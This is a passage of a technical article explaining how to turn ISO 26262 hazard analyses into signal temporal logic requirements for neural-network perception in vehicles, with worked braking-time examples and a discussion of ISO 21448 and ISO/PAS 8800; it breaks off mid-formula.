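# Writing safety requirements for AI perception in temporal logic: from ISO 26262 hazards to formal specifications

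## Hazard analysis, safety goals and temporal logic

A perception component is the part of a driver-assistance or automated-driving system that turns data from cameras, radar or lidar into a list of objects around the vehicle, each with a type and a position. Today it is usually a neural network trained on labelled examples, and its code contains no rule for what a pedestrian looks like. The vehicle maker still has to argue that the vehicle is safe, and the argument starts from English sentences about the vehicle as a whole. "Avoid collisions with pedestrians" is a reasonable requirement for a car, but a tester cannot check a network's output against it. It doesn't specify how soon a pedestrian must appear in the list, how long the entry must stay there, or how far the listed position may be from the true one.

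Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements about the order and timing of events. Computer scientists first used it to check programs and digital circuits, and engineers now apply it to vehicles. Each formula has one meaning, and a program can evaluate it on a recorded drive. Translating a written safety requirement into a formula takes some knowledge of both temporal logic and the safety standard behind the requirement.

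### From a hazard to a safety goal

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it for passenger cars in 2011 and extended it to nearly all road vehicles in 2018. According to the vocabulary volume of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the standard covers hazards that arise when these systems malfunction. A hazard is a potential source of harm caused by the vehicle's behavior, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian.

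The standard's procedure for finding and rating hazards is the hazard analysis and risk assessment, or HARA. Most car makers keep their ratings private for competitive and liability reasons, but a detailed public example exists for buses. In *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications*, Becker, Nasser and Brewer (2020) carried out a HARA for the US Department of Transportation on nine driving automation systems, including an automatic emergency brake that detects pedestrians. They listed each system's functions and considered seven ways a function can go wrong, such as "loss of function", "less than intended" and "when not requested". They counted six functions for the emergency brake and derived 25 malfunctions from them. If the function "detect objects and/or pedestrians" is lost, the bus does not brake, a hazard they call "loss of vehicle deceleration or braking".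 They also searched for control commands that are wrong for the situation and found that one cause is perception software that misjudges the distance to a pedestrian.

A hazard has no rating by itself, because not braking on an empty road harms nobody. Analysts therefore combine it with an operational situation (speed, pedestrian traffic, light, weather) into a hazardous event, and rate the event on three scales:

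- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or death).
- Exposure runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability) and concerns how often the vehicle is in that situation.
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable). It concerns whether the driver or anyone else present can still avert the harm.

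The three ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which ranges from A (lowest) to D (highest). The standard gives the levels in a table, but if no rating is 0, adding the three ratings gives the same result. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Any lower sum is labeled QM, for "quality management", meaning the company's ordinary quality procedures suffice.

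If a car's emergency brake fails to respond to a pedestrian at 50 km/h on a town street, the injury may well be fatal (S3), and cars meet pedestrians in town on almost every trip (E4). If the driver relies on the system and has no time to react, controllability is C3 and the event gets ASIL D. If nine out of ten drivers would still brake in time, controllability is C2 and the level drops to ASIL C. Becker and colleagues rated loss of braking in a bus's emergency brake as ASIL C, assuming a trained driver and a working brake pedal. For the related hazard of insufficient braking in light vehicles, the industry guideline they used for comparison allows anything from QM to ASIL D, so the result depends heavily on the situation the analyst assumes. They rated a bus system that only warned of objects, without braking, as QM. The rating also depends on what the vehicle does with a detection, so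 the same network could be part of a QM system or an ASIL C one.

The analysts derive a safety goal from each hazard. A safety goal is a top-level safety requirement for the whole vehicle, and it takes the highest ASIL of the hazards it addresses. The goal here is "Prevent loss of vehicle deceleration or braking." A second goal, also at ASIL C, is to prevent excessive braking, for instance when nothing is in the bus's path. Both missed and false detections matter, because a network that reported a pedestrian in every frame would help meet the first goal but violate the second.

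Functional safety requirements are derived from the safety goal and state what must happen without saying how the vehicle is built. For the emergency brake, Becker and colleagues suggest ensuring that the signals from the environment sensors are valid, moving to a safe state in time after a failure, and warning the driver. Technical safety requirements then assign these tasks to particular hardware and software, such as the camera's processor. Both kinds of requirement inherit the safety goal's ASIL. ISO 26262 also permits decomposition: if two sufficiently independent elements, such as a camera channel and a radar channel, have redundant requirements for the same goal, each may be developed to a lower ASIL.

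Numerical limits are scarce at every level of the safety analysis. An ASIL sets how rigorously a company must develop and check a part, but it does not specify a distance or a deadline. For a generic bus, Becker and colleagues left the limit on unwanted deceleration as "TBD m/s²" and required only that pedestrian detection have a low rate of missed detections and high robustness in determining the braking distance.

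Schönemann (2019), in *Derive Safety Requirements for Automated Driving*, addresses perception more directly. He starts from a safety goal for automated valet parking, that the system shall prevent a collision between automated vehicles and persons, and breaks it down by the tasks of sensing, planning and acting. For sensing, the system must determine an object's pose (position and orientation), dimensions and velocity within a minimum sensor range. He divides what can go wrong into errors in the measured quantities, uncertainty about whether an object exists, and uncertainty about its class. These quantities suit a formula, but each still needs a limit.

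### The fault tolerant time interval

ISO 26262 supplies one quantity measured in seconds, the fault tolerant time interval, which is the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism intervenes. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) states that the fault detection time interval plus the fault reaction time interval, which ends in a safe state, must be less than the fault tolerant time interval. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020), which applies the scheme to other systems, marks four times: t₁ for the fault, t₂ for its detection, t₃ for the end of the reaction and t₄ for the end of the tolerated interval. The reaction succeeds if t₃ comes before t₄.

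Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) towards a pedestrian standing in the lane 30 m ahead when the camera image freezes at t₁ = 0. The car needs 12.1 m to stop under full braking at 8 m/s², so full braking must begin within 17.9 m. The car covers that distance in 1.29 s, so t₄ is 1.29 s. If the system takes 0.5 s to detect the frozen image and a fallback takes another 0.4 s to bring the brakes to full force, t₃ is 0.9 s, which leaves 0.39 s to spare. At 60 km/h, the car needs 17.4 m to stop, so full braking must begin within 0.76 s. If t₃ is still 0.9 s, the car hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h.

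The example assumes that the tolerated interval ends at the last moment when braking can still prevent the collision. Another analyst could end it at the impact, 2.16 s after the fault, but would then have to count the whole braking manoeuvre as part of the reaction. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) finds that engineers can record definitively when the fault occurs but judge subjectively when the hazardous event starts. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) had already criticised ISO 26262 for calling for the interval and its partition while giving very little guidance on either.

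Neural networks pose a further difficulty. For measuring these intervals, *Automating Fault Detection Time Interval in Automotive Functional Safety Using HIL Simulation* (2025) considers short circuits, stuck sensor values and wrong messages between controllers, which are all faults in a part or a signal. But a network that overlooks a pedestrian may be working exactly as built. Safety engineers call this a functional insufficiency, which newer documents such as ISO/PAS 8800 address.

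The time budget still applies and is calculated the same way, except that the interval now starts when the pedestrian comes into view. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (Cheng, 2023) considers a perception component that runs at 10 frames per second and misses an object continuously from time t until a monitor notices at t + Δ. The car keeps moving during Δ, and if Δ is too long, even full braking comes too late. At 50 km/h, the car travels 1.4 m for every missed frame.

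### Temporal logic and the robustness value

Formulas in linear temporal logic, the simplest of the languages used for driving, have three ingredients, as Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, in *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, explain in their survey. There are statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "a pedestrian is on the road". There are the connectives "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "implies" (→). And there are temporal operators, chiefly G for "always", F for "eventually" and U for "until". One of the survey's examples, with the names spelled out, is

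G (pedestrian on road → (slow down U pedestrian on sidewalk))

A temporal logic formula can state that, at all times, if a pedestrian is on the road, the car slows down until the pedestrian reaches the sidewalk. "Until" in the logic requires the pedestrian to reach the sidewalk eventually, which the English leaves open. If the pedestrian never does, the formula is false even if the car slows down the whole time.

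Linear temporal logic can express the order of events but not how much time passes between them. Metric temporal logic adds time limits, so that "slow down U[0, 5 s] stopped" means slowing down and coming to a stop within five seconds. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds measured values with thresholds, such as a speed below a limit or a position error below half a metre. Mehdipour and colleagues found that STL is the preferred logic for writing rules of the road.

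They also warn that in formal methods a "safety specification" is any formula stating that some undesired outcome never happens. "Stay in lane for all times" qualifies, although changing lanes is acceptable driving. A safety property in a logic paper is therefore different from a safety goal under ISO 26262, and only a HARA connects the two.

STL has a small grammar. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), which describes a software library for checking STL formulas, builds them from comparisons of the form f > c, where f is a function of the measured signals and c is a constant. These are combined using negation, "or", "until" and "since", the past-time counterpart of "until". "Eventually φ" is shorthand for "true until φ", and "always φ" for "not eventually not φ". Time intervals are relative to the moment of evaluation, so F[a,b] at time t refers to the window from t + a to t +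 b.

An STL formula yields more than a verdict of true or false on a recorded run. Its robustness value expresses by how much the run satisfies the formula (positive) or violates it (negative). The rules follow the structure of the formula:

| Formula | Holds at time t if | Robustness value at t |
|---|---|---|
| f > c | f exceeds c at t | f − c |
| ¬φ | φ does not hold | the value of φ with its sign reversed |
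| φ ∧ ψ | both hold | the smaller of the two values |
| φ ∨ ψ | at least one holds | the larger of the two values |
| G[a,b] φ | φ holds throughout the window | the smallest value of φ in the window |
| F[a,b] φ | φ holds at some moment in the window | the largest value of φ in the window |

"Until" combines the last two ideas. Each moment in the window gets a score, which is the smaller of ψ's value at that moment and φ's lowest value up to then. The value of "φ until ψ" is the highest of these scores. "φ implies ψ" is the same as "not φ, or ψ".

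Suppose that a network reports a pedestrian in three successive frames with position errors of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 m, and that the limit is 0.5 m. The margins are 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1 m. The formula "Always, the error is at most 0.5 m" has a robustness value equal to the smallest margin, −0.1 m, so the run violates it. "Eventually, the error is at most 0.5 m" has a value equal to the largest margin, 0.3 m, so the same run satisfies it. The robustness value also shows how narrowly a run passes, which a plain "satisfied" does not. In a control example, Yamaguchi and colleagues show one run that respects a limit of 1.1 with a value of +0.048 and another that breaks it with −0.198.

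Under "always", the value depends only on the worst frame, so one bad frame and a hundred equally bad ones score the same. The value measures distance from a threshold, not lateness, so a report that arrives a tenth of a second after the deadline does not get a score of −0.1 s. When a formula joins a distance and a speed with "and", the rule for "and" compares metres with metres per second, which means little unless the two are scaled first.

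### The shape of a candidate property

With both languages in hand, the hazard of not braking for a pedestrian suggests a formula of this general shape:

G ( (situation ∧ assumptions) → F[0,T] (object reported ∧ error ≤ m) )

A perception requirement can take the form "always, if the hazardous situation and the assumptions hold, then within T seconds the component reports the object with an error of at most m". The outer pattern, "always, premise implies conclusion", is common. Mehdipour and colleagues describe it in a formalisation of German traffic rules for dual carriageways.

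The formula has four parts to fill in. For the car in the example, the situation could be "a pedestrian is in the car's lane, less than 30 m ahead". The assumptions could be "daylight, a clear view, and a speed of at most 50 km/h". The time bound T could be 0.5 s, and the magnitude bound m could be 0.5 m.

The situation comes from the hazardous event in the HARA, but a formula needs more detail, such as a distance in metres. Analysts deliberately keep operational situations broad, because a very detailed one is so rare that it would lower the ASIL. The assumptions come largely from the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. The earlier calculation gives an upper limit for the time bound. The brakes take 0.4 s of the 1.29 s available, which leaves 0.89 s for perception.

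The magnitude bound m is harder to derive, because neither the HARA nor the fault tolerant time interval contains a comparable value. At 50 km/h, a position error of half a metre along the road corresponds to 0.04 s of travel, which hardly matters here. The same error sideways can place a pedestrian who is in the road on the kerb, in which case the car would not brake. Using the same m for both directions is therefore probably a mistake.

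Such a formula is only a candidate property until someone has checked it against the intent of the safety goal, the dynamics of the vehicle and recorded data. This one does not match the intent of the safety goal. At 10 frames per second, a window of 0.5 s with both ends included covers six frames, and "eventually" requires only one of them to be correct. A network that detected the pedestrian only in every sixth frame would satisfy the formula indefinitely, but few emergency braking systems would act on such intermittent detections. A better version requires the report to persist, F[0,T] G[0,D] (object reported ∧ error ≤ m), where D is the time for which the report must stay correct and, like the other numbers in the formula, has to be justified.

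An implication also holds whenever its premise is false, so a drive on which no pedestrian appears satisfies the formula vacuously. The robustness value can mislead in a similar way. Suppose the pedestrian is 29 m away, one metre inside the 30 m limit, and the reported position is off by 2.5 m throughout the window, two metres beyond the error limit. The rule for "or" takes the larger of −1 and −2, so the result is −1 m, because the smallest change that would satisfy the formula is to move the pedestrian back a metre. A variant of STL that Yamaguchi and colleagues support separates inputs (here, where the pedestrian really is) from outputs (what the network reports). With the inputs held fixed, the value is −2 m, which is the network's actual shortfall. This output value is infinite for a run that satisfies the formula only vacuously, so a tester can discard the run as evidence.

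The split between premise and conclusion leads to the idea of a contract, which states what a component may assume and what it guarantees when the assumption holds. The perception component assumes daylight and a clear view and guarantees a timely, accurate report. The braking component assumes such a report and guarantees that the car stops short of the pedestrian. Engineers can then check each component separately, provided that what perception guarantees is at least as strict as what braking assumes. If the brake controller assumes an error of at most 0.3 m and perception guarantees only 0.5 m, both may satisfy their contracts and the car may still hit the pedestrian. Mehdipour and colleagues report that contracts have also been applied to traffic as a whole, where collisions are ruled out if every participant's control software satisfies its contract.

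A contract requires nothing of a component once its assumption fails. In the example, the perception component can report anything after dark and still satisfy the contract, even though the pedestrian is still there. Each assumption an engineer adds makes the guarantee easier to meet but leaves part of the hazard to be covered by something else, such as another sensor, a speed limit, or a rule that switches the system off at dusk. If nothing covers that part, the system can violate the safety goal even when the formula holds on every run.

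### Checking recorded runs and proving all of them

A monitor is a program that evaluates a formula on data. It can run offline, on recorded drives for which people have labelled the ground truth, or online, while the car is moving. Online monitoring has two problems. First, when the pedestrian comes into view, the monitor cannot yet check whether a correct report will follow within half a second. Yamaguchi and colleagues solve this by rewriting the formula to refer to the past and postponing the verdict until the window has closed. The verdict on time t therefore arrives at t + 0.5 s, and the delay uses up part of the time available for detection. Second, position error is measured against the ground truth, and a car on the road has no labels, so an online monitor must use a substitute, such as a second sensor or consistency between frames.

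Monitoring checks only recorded runs, while proof covers every possible run. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) explains that model checking, a form of proof, must establish that the robustness value is positive for every run the system model can produce. The paper instead uses falsification, which searches for a single run with a negative value. An optimiser varies the simulated scenario, using the robustness value to move towards scenarios with smaller margins. The paper is particularly concerned with runs whose value is near zero, where the car touches an obstacle at very low speed, because these mark the border between passing and failing. One negative run proves that the system violates the formula, but a long search that finds none provides only some evidence that the system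 satisfies it.

Proving properties of neural perception is hard partly because the networks are large. Tuncali and colleagues cite AlexNet, an early image-recognition network with 60 million parameters learned from 1.2 million images, and later networks are often far larger. A proof would also have to cover every image that a camera could capture on a street, and nobody has a formula for that set. Proof is more practicable for small, discrete parts of a vehicle, because their states can be enumerated. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) deals with one such part, the logic that switches from a failed driving channel to its backup, where every possible switch-over has to finish within the fault tolerant time interval.

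Even a complete proof applies only to a model of the system and the formula someone wrote down. Cheng observes that formal specifications usually capture only some of the important safety aspects, and that developers often define the operational design domain only implicitly, through the data they collect. In that case, the assumptions in a candidate property are not stated exactly either, so a monitor cannot check whether a given frame satisfies them.

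## What ISO/PAS 8800 adds, and whether perception can be specified at all

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes ISO 26262 as fault-oriented, so the standard doesn't cover a network that works as built but still overlooks a pedestrian. Two later ISO documents address such cases. ISO 21448 (2022) covers functions that depend on sensors and the software that interprets their data, and ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers artificial intelligence in vehicles. Writing a formula for a perception network also requires stating exactly what the network should report, and some researchers doubt that anyone can do this.

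### Unsafe without a fault

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hazard that receives no ASIL in a HARA under ISO 26262. In the example, drivers may let go of the steering wheel only on motorways, and a perception component decides whether the car is on one. The component mistakes a similar road beside the motorway for the motorway itself, so the car offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. The car may then leave its lane and hit another vehicle. Abbaspour and colleagues rate the event S2, E2 and C2, which makes it QM. The corresponding test under ISO 21448 does not consider exposure. It requires further assessment of any hazard with a severity above S0 and a controllability above C0, including this one.

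ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. These are insufficiencies of either specification or performance. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) illustrates the first with a detection range poorly chosen for the roads where the car will drive, and the second with a detector that finds too few obstacles. Either can stay harmless until a triggering condition, such as bad weather or an unusual-looking object, leads to a wrong output. Developers search for such conditions, estimate how likely they are to cause a hazard, and compare the risk with an acceptance criterion. They test known hazardous scenarios and explore for others.

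A formula can itself contain an insufficiency of specification. If it requires a report at 30 m but the car needs one at 60 m, a network can satisfy the formula on every run without removing the hazard.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima also find that ISO 21448 has no concept for sequences of errors. One missed frame is usually harmless because the car can brake harder afterwards, but a long series of missed frames can cause a crash. Temporal logic expresses such sequences well.

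### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

ISO issued ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which can be published sooner than a full International Standard. According to ISO's abstract, it applies to safety-related systems with AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It addresses undesired vehicle behaviour caused by "output insufficiencies", systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements, which include the trained model. For example, missing a pedestrian when the system is otherwise working correctly is an output insufficiency.

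According to the introduction to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), developers handle malfunctions of an AI system by tailoring or extending ISO 26262, and functional insufficiencies by extending ISO 21448. Hazard analysis is out of scope, so the safety goals must come from the vehicle-level work. The document lacks detailed requirements on process or product because, the introduction says, applications vary too widely and the technology changes too fast. Instead, developers build an assurance argument for each project, using evidence to make a structured case that the AI elements are acceptably safe.

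*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example published by the British Standards Institution (BSI), lists many of the mandatory requirements. Developers must trace each refined AI safety requirement either to something outside the AI system, such as a safety requirement allocated to that system, or to a possible cause of functional insufficiencies. They must justify that the refined requirements are adequate. If the system meets them in only part of its input space, developers must report this to the team responsible for the surrounding system. Each test case for an AI component needs pass/fail criteria, which a temporal formula can supply.

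ISO/PAS 8800 also describes safety-related properties that can support the assurance argument. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, list those that concern the model: robustness, generalisation, reliability, predictability, bias and fairness. They consider the list too broad for perception in automated vehicles.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that engineers have already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It finds that they have not done this for level 3 systems, which drive themselves while a person stands ready to take over. The contents list of ISO/PAS 8800 includes a subclause on "Metrics, measurements and threshold design", but a threshold cannot be better justified than the vehicle-level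 risk figure it is derived from.

Guidance on applying ISO/PAS 8800 is at an early stage. The German standards institute's project page, DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, lists 2 June 2026 as the start date for a technical report, ISO/AWI TR 25016. "AWI" stands for approved work item, meaning ISO has accepted the project but has no committee draft yet. BSI's *PD ISO/TR 25016 Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* is open for comments on the proposal and lists no scope. A companion project, DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, began on the same day.

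ISO is also turning ISO/PAS 8800 into a series of International Standards. On 7 October 2026 it registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Part 2*, on general requirements. The scope of Part 1 replaces the three sources of risk with the single term "AI errors", so requirements written now may need new vocabulary later.

### Can anyone specify what a pedestrian looks like?

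ISO 26262 follows the V model of development, in which engineers refine each specification into a more detailed one and verify each step against the one before. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, discuss an objection by Spanfelner and colleagues that the model assumes engineers can fully specify a component's behaviour, which may be impossible for pedestrian recognition. They call such functions "inherently unspecifiable". Rules can only partly define human categories, and people also rely on examples. A training set provides examples, but it is finite and doesn't specify how to classify images outside it.

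Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, refine the claim by distinguishing complete specifications, which allow exactly one output for each permitted input, from partial ones, which allow one or more. They also estimated that without a specification, about half of ISO 26262's verification methods and half of its testing methods no longer apply, even if engineers can interpret the implementation. The estimate weights each method by how strongly the standard recommends it.

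Their first remedy is to avoid the difficult concept. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" has no complete specification, but they think "detect obstacles within 10 meters" could have one, and a car that avoids every obstacle also avoids every pedestrian. They acknowledge that this fails if the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and must know which is the pedestrian. A more common problem is unwanted braking, because drifting plastic bags and clouds of steam also reflect laser light. An exact definition of "obstacle" has to include or exclude them.

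A formula such as "if a pedestrian is in the lane, the component reports one within 0.5 s" can be checked on recorded or simulated drives without defining a pedestrian in terms of pixels. In the formula, "a pedestrian is in the lane" is a signal that is true or false in each frame. Human labellers supply its value for recorded drives, and the simulation program supplies it for simulated ones. Because the word "pedestrian" is still vague, the labelling instructions must specify whether a mannequin or a person in a parked car counts. The unspecifiability argument is sound for the step from pixels to the word "pedestrian", and a proof over all possible camera images would still need the missing pixel-level definition.

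Salay and colleagues reply to the objection with partial specifications, such as necessary conditions. If every pedestrian is less than 9 feet (2.74 m) tall, the system can discard any taller "pedestrian" as a false detection. In the 2018 report the limit is 8 feet (2.44 m), with the caution that it holds only "with high likelihood". A camera also infers height from image size and estimated distance, so if it overestimates the distance by 40%, a person 1.8 m tall comes out at 2.52 m, and a filter with the 8-foot limit would discard a real pedestrian.

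A larger weakness of necessary conditions is that they restrict only what the network reports, so a network that never reports a pedestrian satisfies all of them. They help with the safety goal of avoiding needless braking, but not with the goal of braking when someone is in the road. To address missed detections, engineers need sufficient conditions, which state when the network must report a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki propose that an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing, is a pedestrian. They then point out that "leg" and "torso" are as hard to specify as "pedestrian", which they call the grounding problem. They suggest using a wire-frame model of the body, but its parameters come partly from training examples.

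Consistency conditions avoid the definition. An invariant requires that some change to the input leave the output unchanged. For example, shifting the image one pixel to the right must not change how a pedestrian is classified. A condition on consistency over time can require that a reported object not vanish between frames while it is still in view. Both are easy to check without labels, but a network that misses a pedestrian in every frame, shifted or not, satisfies both.

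Bounds on error relative to the ground truth catch missed detections only if someone has labelled the data, which limits what a partial specification can do on the road. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes FAME, a monitor built from formal specifications that keeps an AI component's output within a "pre-defined safe operating envelope" and can trigger a transition to a safe state. A monitor that checks only the network's output cannot distinguish an empty road from one where the network has missed a lone pedestrian, because the object list is empty in both cases.

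Salay and Czarnecki ask developers to write the strongest partial specification they can and, rather than rely on it alone, to add requirements on the data for training, validation and testing. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) also accepts that a complete specification of correct outputs is feasible only for trivial applications, and focuses on properties that developers can specify.

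### Which requirements fit a formula

Hawkins applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a network that detects stop signs, and Abbaspour and colleagues derive requirements for the component that decides whether hands-off driving is allowed. The table sorts some of the requirements from both, and its last row is a safety goal from Pavlitska and colleagues.

| Requirement | Does it fit a temporal formula? |
|---|---|
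| Place each stop sign within 1.2 m of its true position | Yes, as a magnitude bound |
| If confidence falls below 0.80, request a safe state within 100 ms | Yes, as a time bound |
| If the position drifts by more than 3 m over 30 s, alert the driver and slow to 10 km/h or less | Yes, once someone adds the missing deadline for slowing down |
| Detect stop signs correctly in 95% of frames within 80 m | After rewriting, as persistence for each sign |
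| Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 | No, it is a score for a whole data set |
| Keep accuracy within 2% across urban, suburban and rural areas | No, it compares groups of runs |
| Include equally many samples of every road sign | No, it concerns the data and not the output |
| Detect objects reliably in "previously unseen driving scenarios" | No, no measured signal marks a scenario as unseen |

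The confidence requirement translates almost word for word:

G (confidence < 0.80 → F[0, 0.1 s] safe state requested)

A monitor can check the formula in a moving car, because both signals exist on board. However, the formula applies only when the component reports low confidence. In the hands-off hazard, the component misclassifies an ordinary road as a motorway. If its confidence is 0.95, the premise is false, so the formula holds even while the driver lets go of the wheel.

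Hawkins's 95% requirement counts frames, so it doesn't ensure that the network detects each sign persistently. He starts from the acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles of driving, and notes that the car sees each sign in many frames and that the system architect can specify how many detections per sign the car needs. Suppose a test contains 1,000 signs with equally many frames each. A network that misses every twentieth frame of each sign scores 95%, and the car probably stops every time. The score is the same if the network misses 50 signs completely and detects the rest in every frame, but then the car runs 50 stop signs. A formula that is evaluated separately for each sign, and requires a correct report by a certain distance and for a certain time, distinguishes these two networks.

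Hawkins's requirement on false detections can be translated into a formula in two ways. Where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This can mean that it must report no stop sign in more than 99% of such frames, or that it must never report a non-existent sign with more than 99% confidence. The first reading allows a camera running at 10 frames per second to produce almost one false sign every ten seconds, while the second allows a false sign in every frame if the confidence stays at 98%. Hawkins probably means the first, since the surrounding text concerns false detections in general, but an engineer has to choose one reading to write the formula.

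The accuracy requirements set by Abbaspour and colleagues have a similar problem. They require at least 99% correct classifications and at most one false classification per ten hours. At their minimum rate of five confidence scores per second, ten hours contain 180,000 scores. If each score counts as a classification, the first requirement permits up to 1,800 errors in that time, while the second permits only one.

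Mean average precision combines missed detections, false detections and the overlap between reported and true boxes into one number between 0 and 1. Unlike the truth of a persistence formula, it does not depend on the order of the frames in a test set. Hawkins uses it to cover all three of his stop-sign requirements and says that developers must justify the threshold of 0.90 against them. This is hard because an improvement in one aspect of performance can hide a decline in another.

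A formula can express only part of a robustness requirement. Instead of "in all situations", Hawkins lists six features, such as rain (four levels) and damage to the sign (three degrees). A formula can include any of these in its premise, but if the premise is heavy rain, the formula holds vacuously on every run without it. Whether any runs have heavy rain depends on the test set. The six features give up to 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 cases across 43 classes of sign. Hawkins's data set has about 52,000 images, fewer than one per case, though some combinations cannot occur in practice. His team adds synthetic fog, glare and rain where real samples are lacking.

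Test results can also supply the assumptions of a contract. Hawkins's chosen network keeps the required precision up to a haze level of 0.5, so "haze is at most 0.5" becomes an assumption, and thicker fog has to be handled elsewhere. But 0.5 is a setting for artificial haze in test images. Before a car can check the assumption, an engineer has to relate that setting to something the car can measure, such as visibility in metres.

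### A time interval without a starting point

The time bound in a formula should come from the fault tolerant time interval. For ordinary faults, the start of this interval is easier to determine than the end, according to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*. The start is the harder of the two to determine for a functional insufficiency, because no fault occurs.

Engineers could start the interval when a pedestrian comes into view or at the first missed frame. Both are more practical than treating the network's weakness as the fault, which would start the interval before the car was sold because the weakness has been there since training. They are also more practical than starting with the triggering condition. If low sun blinds the camera, the sun may have been low for ten minutes before any pedestrian appeared.

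These give different answers for the same drive. The car from the earlier example is travelling at 50 km/h, and its brakes need 0.4 s to reach full force, so perception must report the pedestrian by the time they are 17.6 m ahead. Suppose the pedestrian comes into view at 60 m, and the network detects them at first but misses them from 40 m onwards. Perception has 3.1 s if the clock starts when the pedestrian comes into view, but 1.6 s if it starts at the first missed frame. If the network detects the pedestrian again for a single frame at 30 m and then fails, restarting the clock there gives 0.9 s.

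Czarnecki and Kuwajima suggest measuring the total time for which the detector misses the obstacle during an approach, in one stretch or several. This measure does not require a single starting moment. The total alone is not enough, because half a second of missed frames at 55 m leaves plenty of time to brake, but half a second starting at 17.6 m does not.

Another solution is to state the requirement as a distance, as Hawkins does with 80 m. "Whenever a pedestrian is in the lane and at most 17.6 m ahead, the component reports them" has a definite meaning whether or not anything has failed. But the distance depends on the speed. At 60 km/h, the same car needs the report at 24 m.

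## Pedestrians at a crossing: deriving distance, time and position bounds

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020), by engineers at Bosch and the University of York, proposes numbers for the kind of limits that most safety analyses leave unspecified. It starts from one requirement on the whole vehicle: "Ego shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing." Ego is an automated car on UK roads in daylight, in varying weather. Its stereo camera takes 30 images a second, and a neural network draws a bounding box around each pedestrian. The scenario assumes that people cross the road only at the crossing.

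From the vehicle requirement, the team derived three requirements on the detection component:

| Requirement on the component | Reason given |
|---|---|
| When the car is 50 m from the crossing, identify pedestrians on or close to it in their correct position | The car needs about 50 m to stop comfortably from 60 km/h |
| Miss no object in more than 1 in 5 frames | Computing power is limited, and the next component ignores changes that last a single frame |
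| Determine each pedestrian's position to within 50 cm | The team assessed 50 cm as a sufficient safety margin |

The distance and position requirements use "shall", while the one on missed frames uses "should", which in standards usually marks a recommendation. Whoever writes the formula has to either make the missed-frames requirement binding or leave it out.

### Where the 50 metres come from

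Gauerhof and colleagues assume that comfortable braking on a damp road reduces speed by roughly 20 km/h every second. A car travelling at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) then stops in 3 s. Its average speed while braking is half the initial speed, 8.3 m/s, so it covers 25 m. Driving Theory 4 All's *Learning to drive* lists a similar figure from the UK Highway Code, a typical braking distance of 24 m from 64 km/h, plus 12 m that the car covers while the driver is still thinking.

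Multiplying the full speed by the braking time gives exactly 50 m, so the team may have forgotten to halve the result. Alternatively, the extra 25 m could be a deliberate margin that gives the system 1.5 s at full speed to recognise the pedestrian and decide to brake. Brake's *new figures show highway code falls short on stopping distances* reports the same average thinking time, 1.5 s, for human drivers. A forgotten halving is more likely, because the paper describes 50 m as the distance the car takes to stop and mentions no reaction time.

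The 50 m figure would be correct for braking at 10 km/h per second (2.8 m/s²), half the team's rate of 5.6 m/s². The word "comfortable" also fits this gentler braking better. Under *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012), which covers lorries and buses, the emergency phase of automatic braking starts at a demand of 4 m/s², which is below the team's rate.

The chosen braking rate determines how much time perception has. At 5.6 m/s², a report at 50 m leaves 1.5 s, or 45 frames, to spare. At 2.8 m/s², it leaves no spare time. A requirement that gives only the distance does not capture this difference. *Descriptor* (2026), which presents a dataset with infrared images, also uses 50 m as the minimum detection distance, but for a car at 100 km/h. Stopping from that speed within 50 m requires braking at 7.7 m/s², even with zero reaction time.

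### The requirements as formulas

Let d be the car's distance from the crossing in metres. Let "near" be true while a given pedestrian is on or close to the crossing, and "reported" while the component reports that pedestrian. The distance requirement, taken literally, becomes

G ( (d = 50 ∧ near) → reported )

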